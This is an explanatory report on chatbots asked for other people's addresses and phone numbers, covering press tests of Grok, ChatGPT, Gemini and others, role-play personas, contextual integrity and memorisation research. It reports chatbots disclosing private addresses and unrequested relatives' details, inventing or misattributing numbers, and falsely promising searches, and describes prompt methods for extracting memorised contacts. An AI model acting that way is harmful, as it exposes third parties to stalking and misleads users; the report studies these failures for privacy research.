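# Requests for other people's contact details in chatbot role-play: disclosure, false promises and safeguards

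## What a request for someone's contact details involves

A chatbot is a program that replies to people's messages with text from a large language model, a statistical system trained on a very large amount of writing to predict which words are likely to come next. People use chatbots to look up other people, among other things. A user may ask for the home or work address, phone number, e-mail address or account name of a third party, someone who is not in the conversation and usually doesn't know about it. The user may ask a plain assistant or a persona, which is a character that the user or the company behind the product has told the model to play, such as a detective or an all-knowing oracle.

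A correct answer can seriously harm the person whose details are shared. Doxxing means giving out someone's private or hard-to-find details without consent, in a way that exposes them to unwanted contact or worse. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) describes how abusers have for decades bought address records and used them to stalk, assault and even murder people, especially women. A wrong answer can expose a stranger to the same harm, and a flat refusal fails to help the many people who ask for ordinary reasons. The outcome depends a good deal on the deployment, meaning the model as a particular product offers it, with that product's instructions, tools and access to data.

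### Where an answer can come from

Some answers come from the model's training text, which includes a large part of the public web, including contact pages. A model can sometimes reproduce a passage of this text word for word, which researchers call memorisation. It generates the digits from its internal weights without looking anything up, so they may be ten years out of date. Gizmodo (2026), following a report in MIT Technology Review, described a software developer in Israel who began to get customer-service calls because Google's Gemini was giving out his number. Training data is only the presumed source in such cases, because a user who sees a number cannot tell whether the model memorised it, retrieved it or made it up.

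A model with web search can also draw on pages it finds and opens while composing a reply. The results depend on what is online that day, and for private individuals much of that comes from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal records. *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, by Harrison Dupré, reports that Grok gave correct current home addresses for ten of 33 private people. Screenshots show that its answers credited a data broker for some of them.

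A model can also take contact details from its context, the text it has to work with when it replies. A company can connect its customer database, and a user can paste in an e-mail thread or let an assistant read an inbox. The model can then copy a number without recalling it from training or searching the web, and the result is likely to be more accurate than anything from the other sources.

Finally, the model may invent the details. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A birthday can't be worked out from other facts about a person, so a model has no pattern to infer it from if the date wasn't in its training data.

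Kalai and colleagues express this as a lower bound on how often a model generates errors. Suppose a researcher uses a model to classify statements as true or false, counting a statement as true when the model gives it more than a certain probability. If plausible falsehoods far outnumber truths and the model's probabilities are reasonably well calibrated, its error rate when generating statements will be at least about twice its error rate when classifying them. Where there is no pattern to learn, the model misclassifies nearly half of the statements, so the lower bound on its generation error rate is close to 100%. The same analysis predicts that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model, which has been through only the first stage of training, should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

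The same reasoning applies to phone numbers, where a guess is even less likely to be right. A birthday has 364 wrong values for each right one, whereas a seven-digit local number has almost ten million. The few patterns in phone numbers, such as an area code that matches the city, only make a wrong number look right. Later training could in principle teach a model to say when it doesn't know. But Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore one that says "I don't know" when it is unsure.

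### Four outcomes

The simplest outcome is refusal. Sherman asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI whether they could provide "someone's home address", and all four declined, with Claude citing the lack of consent. The question named nobody, so there was nothing to disclose, and the test shows how the chatbots respond by default more than how well they protect a real person's address. Refusals also vary in how much help they offer. ChatGPT's included an offer to help write a polite message asking the person for the details.

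In true disclosure, the model gives real details that belong to the third party. An old address fits this category imperfectly, since it was once correct but somebody else may live there now. When the model invents details, it may present a correctly formatted phone number as the third party's even though the number has no connection with them. That number may be unassigned or belong to a stranger.

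The fourth outcome is a false promise. The model replies that it is searching, or will have the number shortly, in a deployment that cannot search. This is a false capability claim, a statement that the model has done, is doing or can do something its deployment does not allow. Lee (2026), in *Protective Capacity Hallucination*, studied these claims in models playing a protective role, such as a model claiming to be calling the police. Lee distinguished "staff will call", which can be true, from "I'll call", which cannot.

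One reply can combine several of these. For example, a chatbot might promise to search and then present an invented number as the result. This is arguably worse than either alone, because the supposed search gives the user a reason to trust the number.

### The spirit and the former partner

Suppose an app offers an all-knowing character called the spirit, who can find anyone. A user types the full name of a former partner, explains they lost touch, and asks for her phone number. The spirit answers, "I will find her number."

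In a text-only deployment that sentence is false. The model has only its weights and the conversation so far, so it can't look up her number. It might recall the number if it appeared in the training text, but that is unlikely for a private person. If the spirit then announces a number, it is most likely invented. If the spirit asks the user to come back at midnight, nothing will happen before then, because the model runs only when it has a message to answer. This does no harm to a user who treats the whole exchange as theatre, but one who half believes it may wait or pay for another session, and may well dial whatever number appears.

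If the same model has a search tool, it can act on its promise to find the former partner's number. The software may send a query and return her current number, the number of another woman with the same name, or nothing. The model may also never issue the query, which leaves the user where he was in the text-only app, but with better reason to believe the promise. The spirit persona doesn't change any of these outcomes. A correct result gives the former partner's number to someone she may have changed it to avoid.

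In the last version, a furniture shop has dressed up its customer-service chatbot as the spirit for a seasonal promotion and given it access to order records. The former partner once bought a sofa there. The software can now keep the promise "I will find her number" in a second, almost certainly with the right number, and this is the least excusable version. She gave the shop her number for the delivery. A truthful answer here can betray a customer, whereas the text-only spirit risks a lie and a stranger's annoyance.

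### What playing a character does

A model can promise a search that it cannot make because the promise fits the character it has been given. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) starts from how developers set up a chatbot. Before the user's first message, the model receives a preamble that describes a character, often with some sample dialogue. The model then continues the text, and the most plausible continuation is whatever someone who fitted the description would say. If the character is a spirit that knows everything, mentioning a lack of internet access would be out of character. The description is therefore enough to produce the promise, whether or not the model has any belief about its search tools.

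Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improvising performer, using the game of twenty questions as an example. A chatbot that agrees to think of an object has not picked one. It gives answers that fit its earlier answers, so if the player regenerates the final reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well. A phone number that the spirit "sees" can be made up in the same way. Regenerating the reply several times is a rough way to check for this. Invented answers tend to vary between attempts, so a number that keeps changing is probably made up. A number that stays the same may still be wrong, because a false fact stored in the weights comes back much the same each time.

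Their paper concerns base models, and they leave open how well their account applies after further training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend it to current assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is, but it can explain some odd behaviour. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products "in person", wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Many of the characters in the training text are human, and humans can deliver things in person. They can also go away and look up a phone number, so an assistant may falsely promise to do so even when it isn't playing a spirit.

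The third party is real even though the request is made within a fiction. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) distinguish two uses of make-believe. A child who pretends the couch is a fire engine is interested in the imaginary fire engine. Someone who tells a friend to find Orion's belt and look up from there is using an imaginary hunter to point out real stars. The user who asks the spirit for a living woman's number is using make-believe in the second way, to get information about a real person, and if the number is correct, the user can call her.

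Contact details invented for a fictional character harm nobody as long as they match no real person's, a condition that is easy to overlook. Lee (2021) reported in The Korea Times that a business card in the Netflix series "Squid Game" showed a real person's phone number, and that viewers bombarded that person with calls and messages until Netflix announced it would edit the scenes. To prevent this, the British telecoms regulator Ofcom recommends blocks of numbers for television and radio drama, a thousand in each of many area codes, which phone companies cannot assign to customers. The BBC's *The 20,000 fake phone numbers* adds that American productions have traditionally used numbers beginning with 555, some of which are live. A model writing a thriller could use the reserved blocks, but they don't help when the user wants a real person's number and intends to dial it.

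### When giving out a number is proper

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that sharing personal information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. She rejects sorting information into public and private as a way to decide this. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes any flow of information by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person it is about), the type of information, and the "transmission principle", meaning the terms on which it is shared. Those terms might be the subject's consent, a legal requirement, confidence between friends, or a sale. Judging a flow requires specifying all five parameters.

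A plumber's business number and home address show how the parameters differ. Both have the same subject, and a chatbot may be the sender of both. But the plumber published the number so that strangers would ring it, so a stranger who gets it from a chatbot is an intended recipient, on the plumber's own terms. The plumber shared the home address with the bank, the neighbours and perhaps the tax office, each for its own purpose.

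When a paper record in a courthouse is put online, its words stay the same, but the recipients and terms of access change. Nissenbaum compares these parameters before and after to answer the usual objection that an address is already in a public register. Sherman notes that seeing the paper file required knowing roughly where the subject lived, travelling to a government building and completing the steps for obtaining the record, whereas finding the online version requires little more than a name. A chatbot that condenses several such records into one sentence reduces the effort further.

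*A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) applies the scheme to requests made in conversation. In one example, a shopper is chatting about laptops when another shopper or a courier asks for their home address. Neither asker needs it. Once the shopper has bought something, the shop does need an address, but the request should come from its delivery team rather than its marketing staff. In the paper's baseline simulations, in which language models played both parties, the holder of the information always shared it with the rightful recipient and never shared it when the asker had neither a need nor a relevant role. Leaks were more common when the need was real but the asker was the wrong person than when the asker had a suitable job but no present need. The holders were guarding their own details, so the result transfers only loosely to a chatbot guarding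 somebody else's. It still points to a difficulty for the spirit, because someone who should not have a number can have a good reason for wanting it.

People have many good reasons to ask for someone's contact details. They may be looking for a brother they last saw at a funeral, or an aunt who emigrated. A claimant has to get court papers to a defendant, and a reporter wants to put an allegation to its subject before publication. A stalker wants the same details and can give any of these reasons. Anupam Datta, who has worked with Nissenbaum on formal versions of her theory of contextual integrity, has urged her to add a sixth parameter for how the recipient will use the information, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded. This parameter would distinguish the reporter from the stalker in theory, but a chatbot still couldn't tell them apart because it has only the user's account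 of himself.

The chatbot can sometimes help with the user's purpose without giving out the number. ChatGPT's reply to Sherman mentioned courts and process servers, who deliver legal papers under rules set by law. A reporter can often reach a company's director through the office. A relative who is still in touch with the lost brother can pass on a message, and the brother can decide whether to answer. If a mutual friend were willing to ask the former partner, she could make the same choice.

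## What chatbots did when people asked for addresses and phone numbers

Most of the public evidence comes from journalists who entered names into chatbots and reported the responses, and from people who received calls meant for someone else. This evidence dates from June 2025 to November 2026 and shows three kinds of failure: a chatbot gives a third party's details to a user who asked for them, adds details the user did not ask for, or sends the user to a stranger. A product can avoid one of these failures and still have the others. For example, a filter that refuses every request for a private person's address does not stop a chatbot from giving out a man's mobile number as a pharmacy's.

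### Details given on request

Harrison Dupré published the largest test at Futurism in December 2025. Futurism's reporters used the free web version of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and entered the names of 33 people who are not public figures. Some prompts were just a name followed by the word "address". Ten replies gave the person's current home address, seven gave a former home address, and four included a correct work address. In about a dozen more, Grok gave addresses and other details for people the reporters hadn't meant. It refused outright once. The counts add up to slightly more than 33, so some replies were probably counted twice, and percentages based on them would be misleading.

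A work address is not a near miss, since a stalker can wait outside an office as easily as outside a house.

The reporters do not explain in the article how they picked the names, which they describe as those of everyday Americans, or how they checked the answers. They must have known the right address to call another one outdated, which suggests that they chose people whose addresses they could confirm. American data brokers hold unusually complete records, so the reporters might well have found less if they had tested names from another country.

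ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined comparable prompts and cited privacy. The article doesn't give the number of names the reporters tried on each chatbot, so disclosure rates can't be compared. But the refusals make it harder to excuse Grok on the grounds that any chatbot connected to the web will end up repeating what is there, because these three large competitors worked from much the same web.

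xAI's own documents treated the matter unevenly. Harrison Dupré found that Grok's model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety measures, promised filters that reject certain classes of harmful request. Requests for personal information were not on its list. The terms of service did forbid "violating a person's privacy", but those terms bind the user, and a user who is looking for a former partner against her will is unlikely to be stopped by them.

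A chatbot's first reply can also look safer than the rest of the conversation. In May 2026, Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that ChatGPT first described a professor's details as unavailable, then offered a deeper search and produced a home address. The first reply would have passed most tests, but it meant only that the model hadn't found the address yet. It included no judgement that the address should stay private, so the model had no reason to withhold it once a further search succeeded. In another of Guo's cases, Gemini gave out a researcher's phone number.

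Sherman saw a milder form of this in January 2026. After Gemini and ChatGPT refused his requests, he asked where else he could find somebody's address. Gemini named several people-search sites, while ChatGPT gave general categories of source and named data brokers only when he asked for them. Both added warnings about stalking and harassment. Sherman prefers ChatGPT's answer because it left the user one more step, though he concedes that an ordinary search engine would have led to the same sites. A refusal followed by directions protects the third party less than the refusal alone suggests, although neither chatbot disclosed anything about a real person here, and someone trying to serve court papers could have used the same information.

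### One reporter's number, five chatbots

In the May 2026 Gizmodo article *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, Novak (2026) described asking for his own contact details, which let him check the answers without exposing anyone else. The results were mixed.

| Chatbot | Reply to the request for his phone number | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A real number that he no longer has | A former home address; the number of a namesake near Los Angeles |
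| Grok | Refused | Noted that he was asking for his own number |
| Claude | Refused | Still refused when told that he had once shared the number |
| Perplexity | Refused | His user name on the messaging app Signal |
| Gemini | Refused | Two e-mail addresses that he publishes himself |

ChatGPT said it could not verify whether the number, which Novak had used for many years before he moved to Australia, was still current. Perplexity, a search service built on language models, withheld the phone number but gave his Signal user name, which also lets a stranger message him. A rule about phone numbers apparently did not cover other ways of reaching a person. Novak then typed in a number he gives out freely and asked whose it was. Gemini named him, but the other four refused.

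Grok's refusal, five months after Futurism's test, was the surprising result. It still declined after Novak pressed it repeatedly and claimed it was a matter of life and death.

The simplest explanation is that xAI changed the product. Futurism's article had brought it bad publicity, and companies often revise chatbots. But xAI did not respond to Futurism's request for comment and appears to have made no public statement about the test since. The company has meanwhile changed its name, and Dent (2026) calls it SpaceXSI in *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data*.

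The two requests also differed in ways that might matter. Futurism asked for private people's addresses, and Novak asked for a journalist's phone number. That difference can't be the full explanation, because Grok also gave Futurism current phone numbers that nobody had requested. The wording may matter more. A bare name and the word "address" resemble a search query, whereas a plea about life and death resembles pressure, which developers train models to be wary of. Grok had also worked out that Novak was asking, perhaps from the account he was using. That should have made the request seem more innocent, although a chatbot can't be sure that the person typing owns the account.

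The remaining possible explanation is chance. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and an address the next. But Futurism got only one flat refusal across 33 names, which makes chance a poor explanation on its own. A change in the product seems the most likely cause, but only repeating Futurism's prompts on a newer Grok, with similar names and several attempts at each, could settle the question. Nobody appears to have published such a test. OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals*, an entry in its AI incident monitor, links to five news articles from 5 to 8 December 2025, but these seem to cover Futurism's findings rather than report further tests.

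### Details nobody asked for

Futurism asked Grok only for addresses, but it often gave far more. Given one first and last name, it returned the person's current home address, previous addresses, work address, e-mail address and phone number, all accurate. Another reply named several of the person's children, and others listed relatives with their own addresses. Such replies expose more people when the family is larger, and users had shown no interest in most of them.

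Data brokers' pages probably account for much of this. A broker lists a person's addresses, phone numbers and relatives together because it sells the profile as a whole. A model that summarises the page to answer a question about one of these details can easily include the others.

In two cases Grok showed the reporters a pair of replies, marked A and B, and asked them to choose one. Both replies in each pair listed names with contact details, and one of them included the person's current address. Developers commonly use paired replies to learn which answers people prefer, and may train later models on the results. Harrison Dupré doesn't say what xAI did with the choices. If xAI used them this way, choosing the list with the correct address would have counted as a preference for disclosing it.

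Unrequested details other than addresses can also do harm. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1443* (2026) records that in February 2026 Grok publicly gave an adult performer's legal name and date of birth, although the user had not asked for them. The performer said she had worked to keep both private. Impersonation accounts then reportedly appeared, along with reposts of stolen material under her legal name. The entry relies on a single news report and can't show that Grok's reply caused the impersonation or the reposts. But people-search sites let users search by legal name, so revealing the name of someone who works under a pseudonym can help others find their contact details.

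A question about a place can produce the same result. In late November 2025 the founder of the media company Barstool Sports posted a photograph of his front lawn on the social network X after somebody vandalised it. The picture showed no address. Another user liked the mailbox and asked Grok, which answers questions publicly on X, where this was. Grok could have answered with the name of the town, but according to Wilkins, in *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy’s Home Address*, it gave the owner's name and what appeared to be his exact street address.

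Wilkins compared the address with street-level photographs, which seemed to show the same yard, but he acknowledged that Grok might have identified someone else's house. The reply received more than 1.3 million views, according to X. A disclosure in a private chat reaches one user, but Grok posted this one where everyone following the quarrel could see it, and the person who had asked could not keep it to himself.

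### Calls meant for somebody else

In the next group of cases, people had asked for a business's contact details, a clearly proper request. In June 2025 The Guardian reported that a man waiting for an overdue train asked Meta's assistant in WhatsApp for the train operator's customer-service number. The assistant gave him the private mobile number of an unconnected man 170 miles away. Guo reported that Gemini had similarly given out the number of the software developer in Israel as a company's customer-service line.

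The best-documented case comes from Spain. *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono...* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), a report in the newspaper El País, describes a 39-year-old engineer who gave only his first name, Fernando. In August 2026, a woman messaged him on WhatsApp to demand a refund from an online pharmacy, eight days after placing her order. When he said he was a private individual, she apologised and sent a screenshot in which Gemini Flash, a Google model, gave his number as the pharmacy's.

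Fernando counted at least eight calls and messages by October. One man wanted a used mountain bike, another person was following up on an order of mangoes in Toledo, and a third asked where to leave a car for cleaning. Gemini Flash had given out the number in nearly all the cases he could trace. In the exception, ChatGPT had told a Russian looking for work as a cook that the number belonged to a restaurant.

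People who wrote to Fernando were exposed too. One woman, who thought she was writing to a clinic, sent him a long question about an intimate medical treatment, with her name and profile picture attached. He blocked her at once, but a less considerate stranger might have kept the message. Users in these cases send their own private information to a stranger because they were given a wrong number, and the chatbot's maker may never learn of it.

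It is still unclear why so many different questions produced one man's number. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) reports two explanations that experts gave El País. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, thinks the number may once have appeared on commercial web pages and entered the training data from there. Fernando has had the line only since 2021 and suspects it used to belong to a company. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, suggests the models may have made the number up. Language models don't choose digits evenly, so they produce certain combinations repeatedly.

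Each explanation fits part of the evidence. A model that had learned the number from an old company's listing should connect it mainly with that company's trade, but it came up for pharmacies, bicycles, fruit, car cleaning and a restaurant. This looks more like a default the model gives when it has no answer. But two companies' models produced the same number. Spanish mobile numbers have nine digits, so two models would hardly ever invent the same one independently unless they generate digits in very similar ways. A filler number copied into many unrelated business pages would explain both facts, but there is no direct evidence for that either, and an ordinary web search for Fernando's number found nothing. Google attributed the problem to a possible hallucination, the usual term for a model's invented statements, but that doesn't explain why it kept happening to him.

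The count of eight calls almost certainly understates how often the models gave out the number, since many users would have noticed the error or never dialled. When a model invents a number that belongs to nobody, the error goes unrecorded because there is nobody to complain.

The two chatbot tests described earlier also produced wrong people, but through a different error. ChatGPT gave Novak the number of another Matt Novak, and Grok returned lists of people with similar names. These details were apparently real and correctly labelled, but the chatbot had matched the request to the wrong person. A user can sometimes spot this from a middle name or a city. Fernando's callers had nothing to check, because the number was labelled with the pharmacy's name.

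The user can also be the victim. Rueda (2026), in *Cuando la IA da tu número de teléfono a desconocidos*, quotes Petrini on cases in which Google's AI summaries displayed false customer-service numbers, copied correctly from web pages where fraudsters had planted them.

### The defence that the data was already public

Harrison Dupré acknowledges a defence of Grok, which is that it searches databases that are already open to anyone and generally don't break US federal privacy law. Novak adds that in the twentieth century every American city distributed a phone book listing nearly everyone's number and address, and people considered this normal.

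The defence has some force. A determined stalker could already buy contact details from data brokers without Grok, and the brokers' pages would stay up even if every chatbot refused. People also publish some contact details on purpose. Gemini gave someone who wanted to reach Novak two e-mail addresses that Novak had published so that people would write to him, which was helpful and harmless.

The counterargument is that the effort of finding this data protected people, and chatbots reduce that effort. Harrison Dupré describes people-search sites as crowded and hard to use. Someone searching them by hand has to sort through outdated entries and people with the same name. By her account, Grok appeared to do this work itself, checking the databases against social media profiles, workplace websites and school records, and then gave a confident answer. This extends Sherman's argument about paper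 records.

For ten years, the effort needed to find Novak's old number was probably its only protection. ChatGPT seems to have taken the number from a PDF of a public-records request that he had sent to the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer-protection agency, in 2016. Anybody could open the document, but hardly anybody would have done so to find a journalist's phone number. The phone book is a weaker precedent than it looks because it also took effort to use. It covered one area, so the reader had to know where the person lived. A subscriber could also ask to be left out.

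Not every result suggests that chatbots save a great deal of effort. For about a dozen of the names Futurism tested, Grok returned a list of similar people and asked for more information, which left the user roughly where a broker's search page would have. Nobody has timed a person with a search engine against a chatbot on the same names, so the claim is plausible but unmeasured. The saving is probably largest for obscure documents and smallest for people whom brokers already list clearly.

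The defence that the information was already public doesn't work for misdirection. Even if Fernando's number had once been public, he could find no page that said it belonged to a pharmacy. The performer's legal name existed somewhere, but that would not settle whether Grok should link it to her stage name in front of an audience. The contextual-integrity scheme classifies information by the terms on which it was available, so it distinguishes the e-mail addresses that Novak publishes from the address in his old records request, although both were online.

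### How far the tests reach

The Grok test shows that a widely available chatbot gave out private people's current addresses in reply to trivial prompts. Ten correct addresses among 33 names can't be a fluke. A single refusal is much weaker evidence that a chatbot is safe. A chatbot that discloses an address in one attempt out of ten will pass a one-question test nine times out of ten, and will get through ten questions without disclosing an address about a third of the time. A tester would need 29 attempts in a row without a disclosure to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in ten. Novak's four refusals come from tests involving one man's number and a handful of messages to each product, and Sherman's from a question that named nobody.

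The results also go out of date as chatbots change. Sherman recorded which versions he used, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later testers can at least see what has changed. Novak named only the product, which makes even that difficult. A chatbot's behaviour may also depend on the user's account, country and settings, whether it searches the web for the question, and which pages it finds. No tester varied these factors one at a time, so the results don't separate live search from memorisation. Researchers can measure memorisation on its own.

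Cases that reach the press are also a skewed sample. Editors have little reason to run a story about a chatbot that declined, and a person who gets one puzzling call will usually forget it. The cases prove that each failure happens, but they don't show how often, or which company's product is worst.

The doctoral student Yael Eiger, with Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva, is conducting a more systematic study of how people can use chatbots to find personal information. Guo's article covers this research, according to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026). The lab described the work as ongoing in May 2026, and the group does not appear to have published results since.

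Every tester spoke to the plain assistant, not to a persona such as a detective or a spirit asked to find a former partner. A persona might lead an assistant to give out details it would otherwise refuse to share, or it might make no difference to a product like the Grok of December 2025, which rarely refused anyway. The tests also provide little evidence about false promises, because when ChatGPT offered a deeper search for the professor, it had a search tool and could do what it offered.

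## How much contact information models memorise

Researchers measure memorisation separately from web search by using open models with no search tool and public training text. Their results suggest that models memorise a fair number of e-mail addresses but far fewer phone numbers, and seldom a private person's number.

### How training stores a phone number

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or groups of digits. At each point in a training document, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the token that actually comes next more probable in that context.

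Suppose a web page reads "For bookings call Ana on 555-0142", a number reserved for fiction. A model can learn from thousands of other pages that a number follows "call Ana on", but it can learn to predict the last four digits only by storing a link between those words and those digits. Training on a single copy of the page changes the model's weights very little. If the line appears at the foot of hundreds of pages, each copy changes the weights in the same direction, and the digits may eventually become the most probable continuation.

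Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, write the probability of a whole continuation as a product:

P(y₁ … yₙ | prompt) = P(y₁ | prompt) × P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | prompt, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

If each digit is one token and a model gives each correct digit of a seven-digit number a probability of 0.9, it will produce the full number 48% of the time. A model that has stored nothing about the number gives each correct digit a probability of only about 0.1, so it will almost never produce the full number.

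### The test for memorisation

To test for memorisation, a researcher cuts a training document just before a phone number and gives the model the text before the cut. The model continues the text by always choosing the most probable next token, a method known as greedy decoding. The researcher then checks whether the output matches the original exactly.

A model has memorised a phone number, for prompts of k tokens, if it produces the number under greedy decoding when prompted with the k tokens that precede the number in its training data.

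The definition is so strict that it can miss numbers the model has stored. If the model gives a wrong digit a probability of 0.5 and the right one 0.45, greedy decoding always picks the wrong digit, but a chatbot that chooses its tokens partly at random would pick the right one nearly half the time. Cooper and colleagues add that failing the test doesn't show that the text was missing from the training data.

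Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, trace the method of extracting training text from models to Carlini and colleagues, who in 2021 found memorised licences and code in GPT-2's output. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from an early version of ChatGPT.

### What the Pythia models reproduced

Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, ran the test on Pythia, a family of open models in several sizes. All were trained on the Pile, a public collection that includes web pages, research papers and e-mails. The researchers wrote software to find e-mail addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which identify devices on the internet. Because many ten-digit strings are other numbers, such as part numbers, they checked a sample by hand and kept 483 genuine items. Each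 prompt was up to 80 tokens of the text before the item.

Pythia-6.9B, which has 6.9 billion weights, exactly reproduced 13.6% of the items (about 66). Pythia-160M, which is about forty times smaller, reproduced 2.7% (about 13). These totals hide a large difference between e-mail addresses and phone numbers, which appears when the paper's percentages are converted to counts.

| Pythia model | E-mail addresses reproduced (of 214) | Phone numbers reproduced (of 142) |
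|---|---|---|
| 160M | 5 | 2 |
| 410M | 18 | 5 |
| 1B | 27 | 3 |
| 1.4B | 35 | 3 |
| 2.8B | 42 | 2 |
| 6.9B | 42 | 6 |

The other 127 items were IP addresses. Larger models reproduced more e-mail addresses, up to a point, but the phone counts are too small to show a trend. The largest model reproduced six of 142 phone numbers, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 9%. Even the low end would matter, because Subramani and colleagues estimate that the Pile contains about 307,000 North American phone numbers.

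They also conclude that longer training increases memorisation, but their results give this little support. They compared versions of Pythia-6.9B from about halfway through training to the end, and its average score stayed flat. Most of the memorisation may have happened in the first half of training, which they did not measure.

That score also needs careful interpretation because it gives credit for partly correct answers. It runs from 0 to 1 and falls as the number of characters needing correction rises. With only ten tokens of preceding text, the model still averaged 0.34, which Subramani and colleagues take as a sign of rampant memorisation. But "@gmail.com" makes up half of a twenty-character address, so a model that gets only the provider right can score 0.5.

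### Memory or a good guess

A model can also complete a text correctly because the text is predictable, so Cooper and colleagues run the same test on comparable text that was not in the model's training data. The open model OLMo 2 32B reproduced ten-token Wikipedia passages from outside its training data about 24% as often as passages from inside it, which means that roughly a quarter of its apparent memorisation was false positives.

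Subramani and colleagues report no comparison of this kind. Such a comparison matters even for phone numbers, which are hard to guess at random, because the prompt may already contain most of the digits. Luo, Chen and colleagues found this in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026), which tested three multilingual models in 32 languages. The largest, with 13 billion weights, reproduced 0.23% of phone numbers and 1.08% of e-mail addresses when given the text that preceded them. The phone numbers it got right overlapped with the prompt by 85% on average, against 18% for the ones it missed. Many of the correct numbers followed a fax number that differed by a digit or two.

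Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overstated the privacy risk, since almost nothing remained once they excluded prompts that revealed the answer. Even before that exclusion, their rates were much lower than Pythia's. The two groups used different models and training text. The Pile may repeat its contact details more often, but nobody seems to have tested that explanation.

A model can produce a third party's e-mail address by recalling it from training data or by guessing it from her name. She may not care which, because a stranger can write to her either way, but the difference matters for prevention. Filtering her address out of the training data keeps the model from memorising it. The model can still guess the address by combining her first name and surname with a popular provider's domain.

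### What blank e-mail headers produced

The Pythia test starts from the exact words that preceded a number, which an ordinary user would rarely have. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, tried prompts that contained no training text. They used seven open models trained on the Pile, which includes a processed copy of about half a million e-mails from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. In one experiment they gave the models e-mail headers whose fields, such as recipient and subject, were empty, and collected the text the models generated next.

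GPT-J-6B, the largest of the seven models, received 5,000 of these headers in each of three runs. Each run produced an average of 374 distinct e-mail addresses that appear in the Enron messages.

In an average run, the model produced 4,963 different strings that looked like e-mail addresses, of which only 7.5% matched. The smaller GPT-Neo-1.3B did much worse when the prompts were sentences that invited an address or phone number, writing an average of 1,632 address-like strings, of which 27 matched, and 939 phone-like strings, of which 15 matched. An earlier study reported 245 e-mail addresses from the same model and prompts without separating real ones from invented ones. A model will nearly always write something in the right format after "please send an email to", so a count of well-formed addresses mostly measures how well it has learned the format.

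The matched figures have errors in both directions. Makhlouf and colleagues checked only against Enron, so they would have missed real addresses from elsewhere in the Pile. But many Enron addresses follow the company's usual pattern of first name and surname, so the model may have built some of them from that pattern instead of memorising them. Office phone numbers often share their first digits, which leaves fewer digits to guess.

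How often a contact detail appeared in the training data most affected whether the models produced it. In 315,000 replies, the seven models together produced three of the 1,806 e-mail addresses that occur once in the training data. They produced 1,191, or 27%, of the 4,422 addresses that occur at least 50 times. The rate barely rose until an address had appeared more than 13 times. Phone numbers followed the same pattern, with the models producing 1.4% of those that occur once and 26% of those that occur at least 46 times.

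An e-mail signature can easily appear that many times, because every message and quoted reply copies it. A professional who has posted to a public mailing list for years is therefore much more exposed than someone whose number appears on one old page. The former partner in the spirit example is probably in the second group.

The number of matched e-mail addresses also rose with model size. With blank headers, it went from 6 per run for Pythia-160M to 263 for Pythia-1.4B, a model about nine times larger. Replacing the blank headers with the opening words of real Enron messages made little difference to the number of matched e-mail addresses, but it raised the number of matched phone numbers from 76 to 180 per run for GPT-J-6B.

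### Starting from a name

A blank header yields somebody's address, but the person typing cannot choose whose. Someone who wants the former partner's number has to start from her name. Luo and colleagues gave three models a name and asked for the matching phone number, and the models did very badly. When the prompt contained no other detail about the person, no model gave a correct number. When the prompt contained more detail, the largest model succeeded 12 times, always in Russian, and each time the e-mail address in the prompt already contained the phone number's digits. The models gave correct e-mail addresses somewhat more often, and about 80% of these were at large public providers, chiefly Gmail, with the person's name before the @ sign.

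For *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) built a browser tool called LMP2 (Language Model Privacy Probe) to test GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI model from 2024. They recruited 303 residents of the European Union. Each participant entered a full name, chose three features from a list of 50 and typed in the true answers. The tool then queried the model and showed its top guesses for the participant to judge.

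Overall, 45% of the top guesses were correct. GPT-4o did best on features with few possible values, such as sex or gender (94%) and eye colour (72%). It got the place of residence right for 7 of 24 people and the date of birth for 2 of 44. Only four participants chose their phone number, and GPT-4o got none right. In a separate part of the study, with famous and made-up names, several models tended to answer "+1", the country code for North America, when the tool asked for a phone number.

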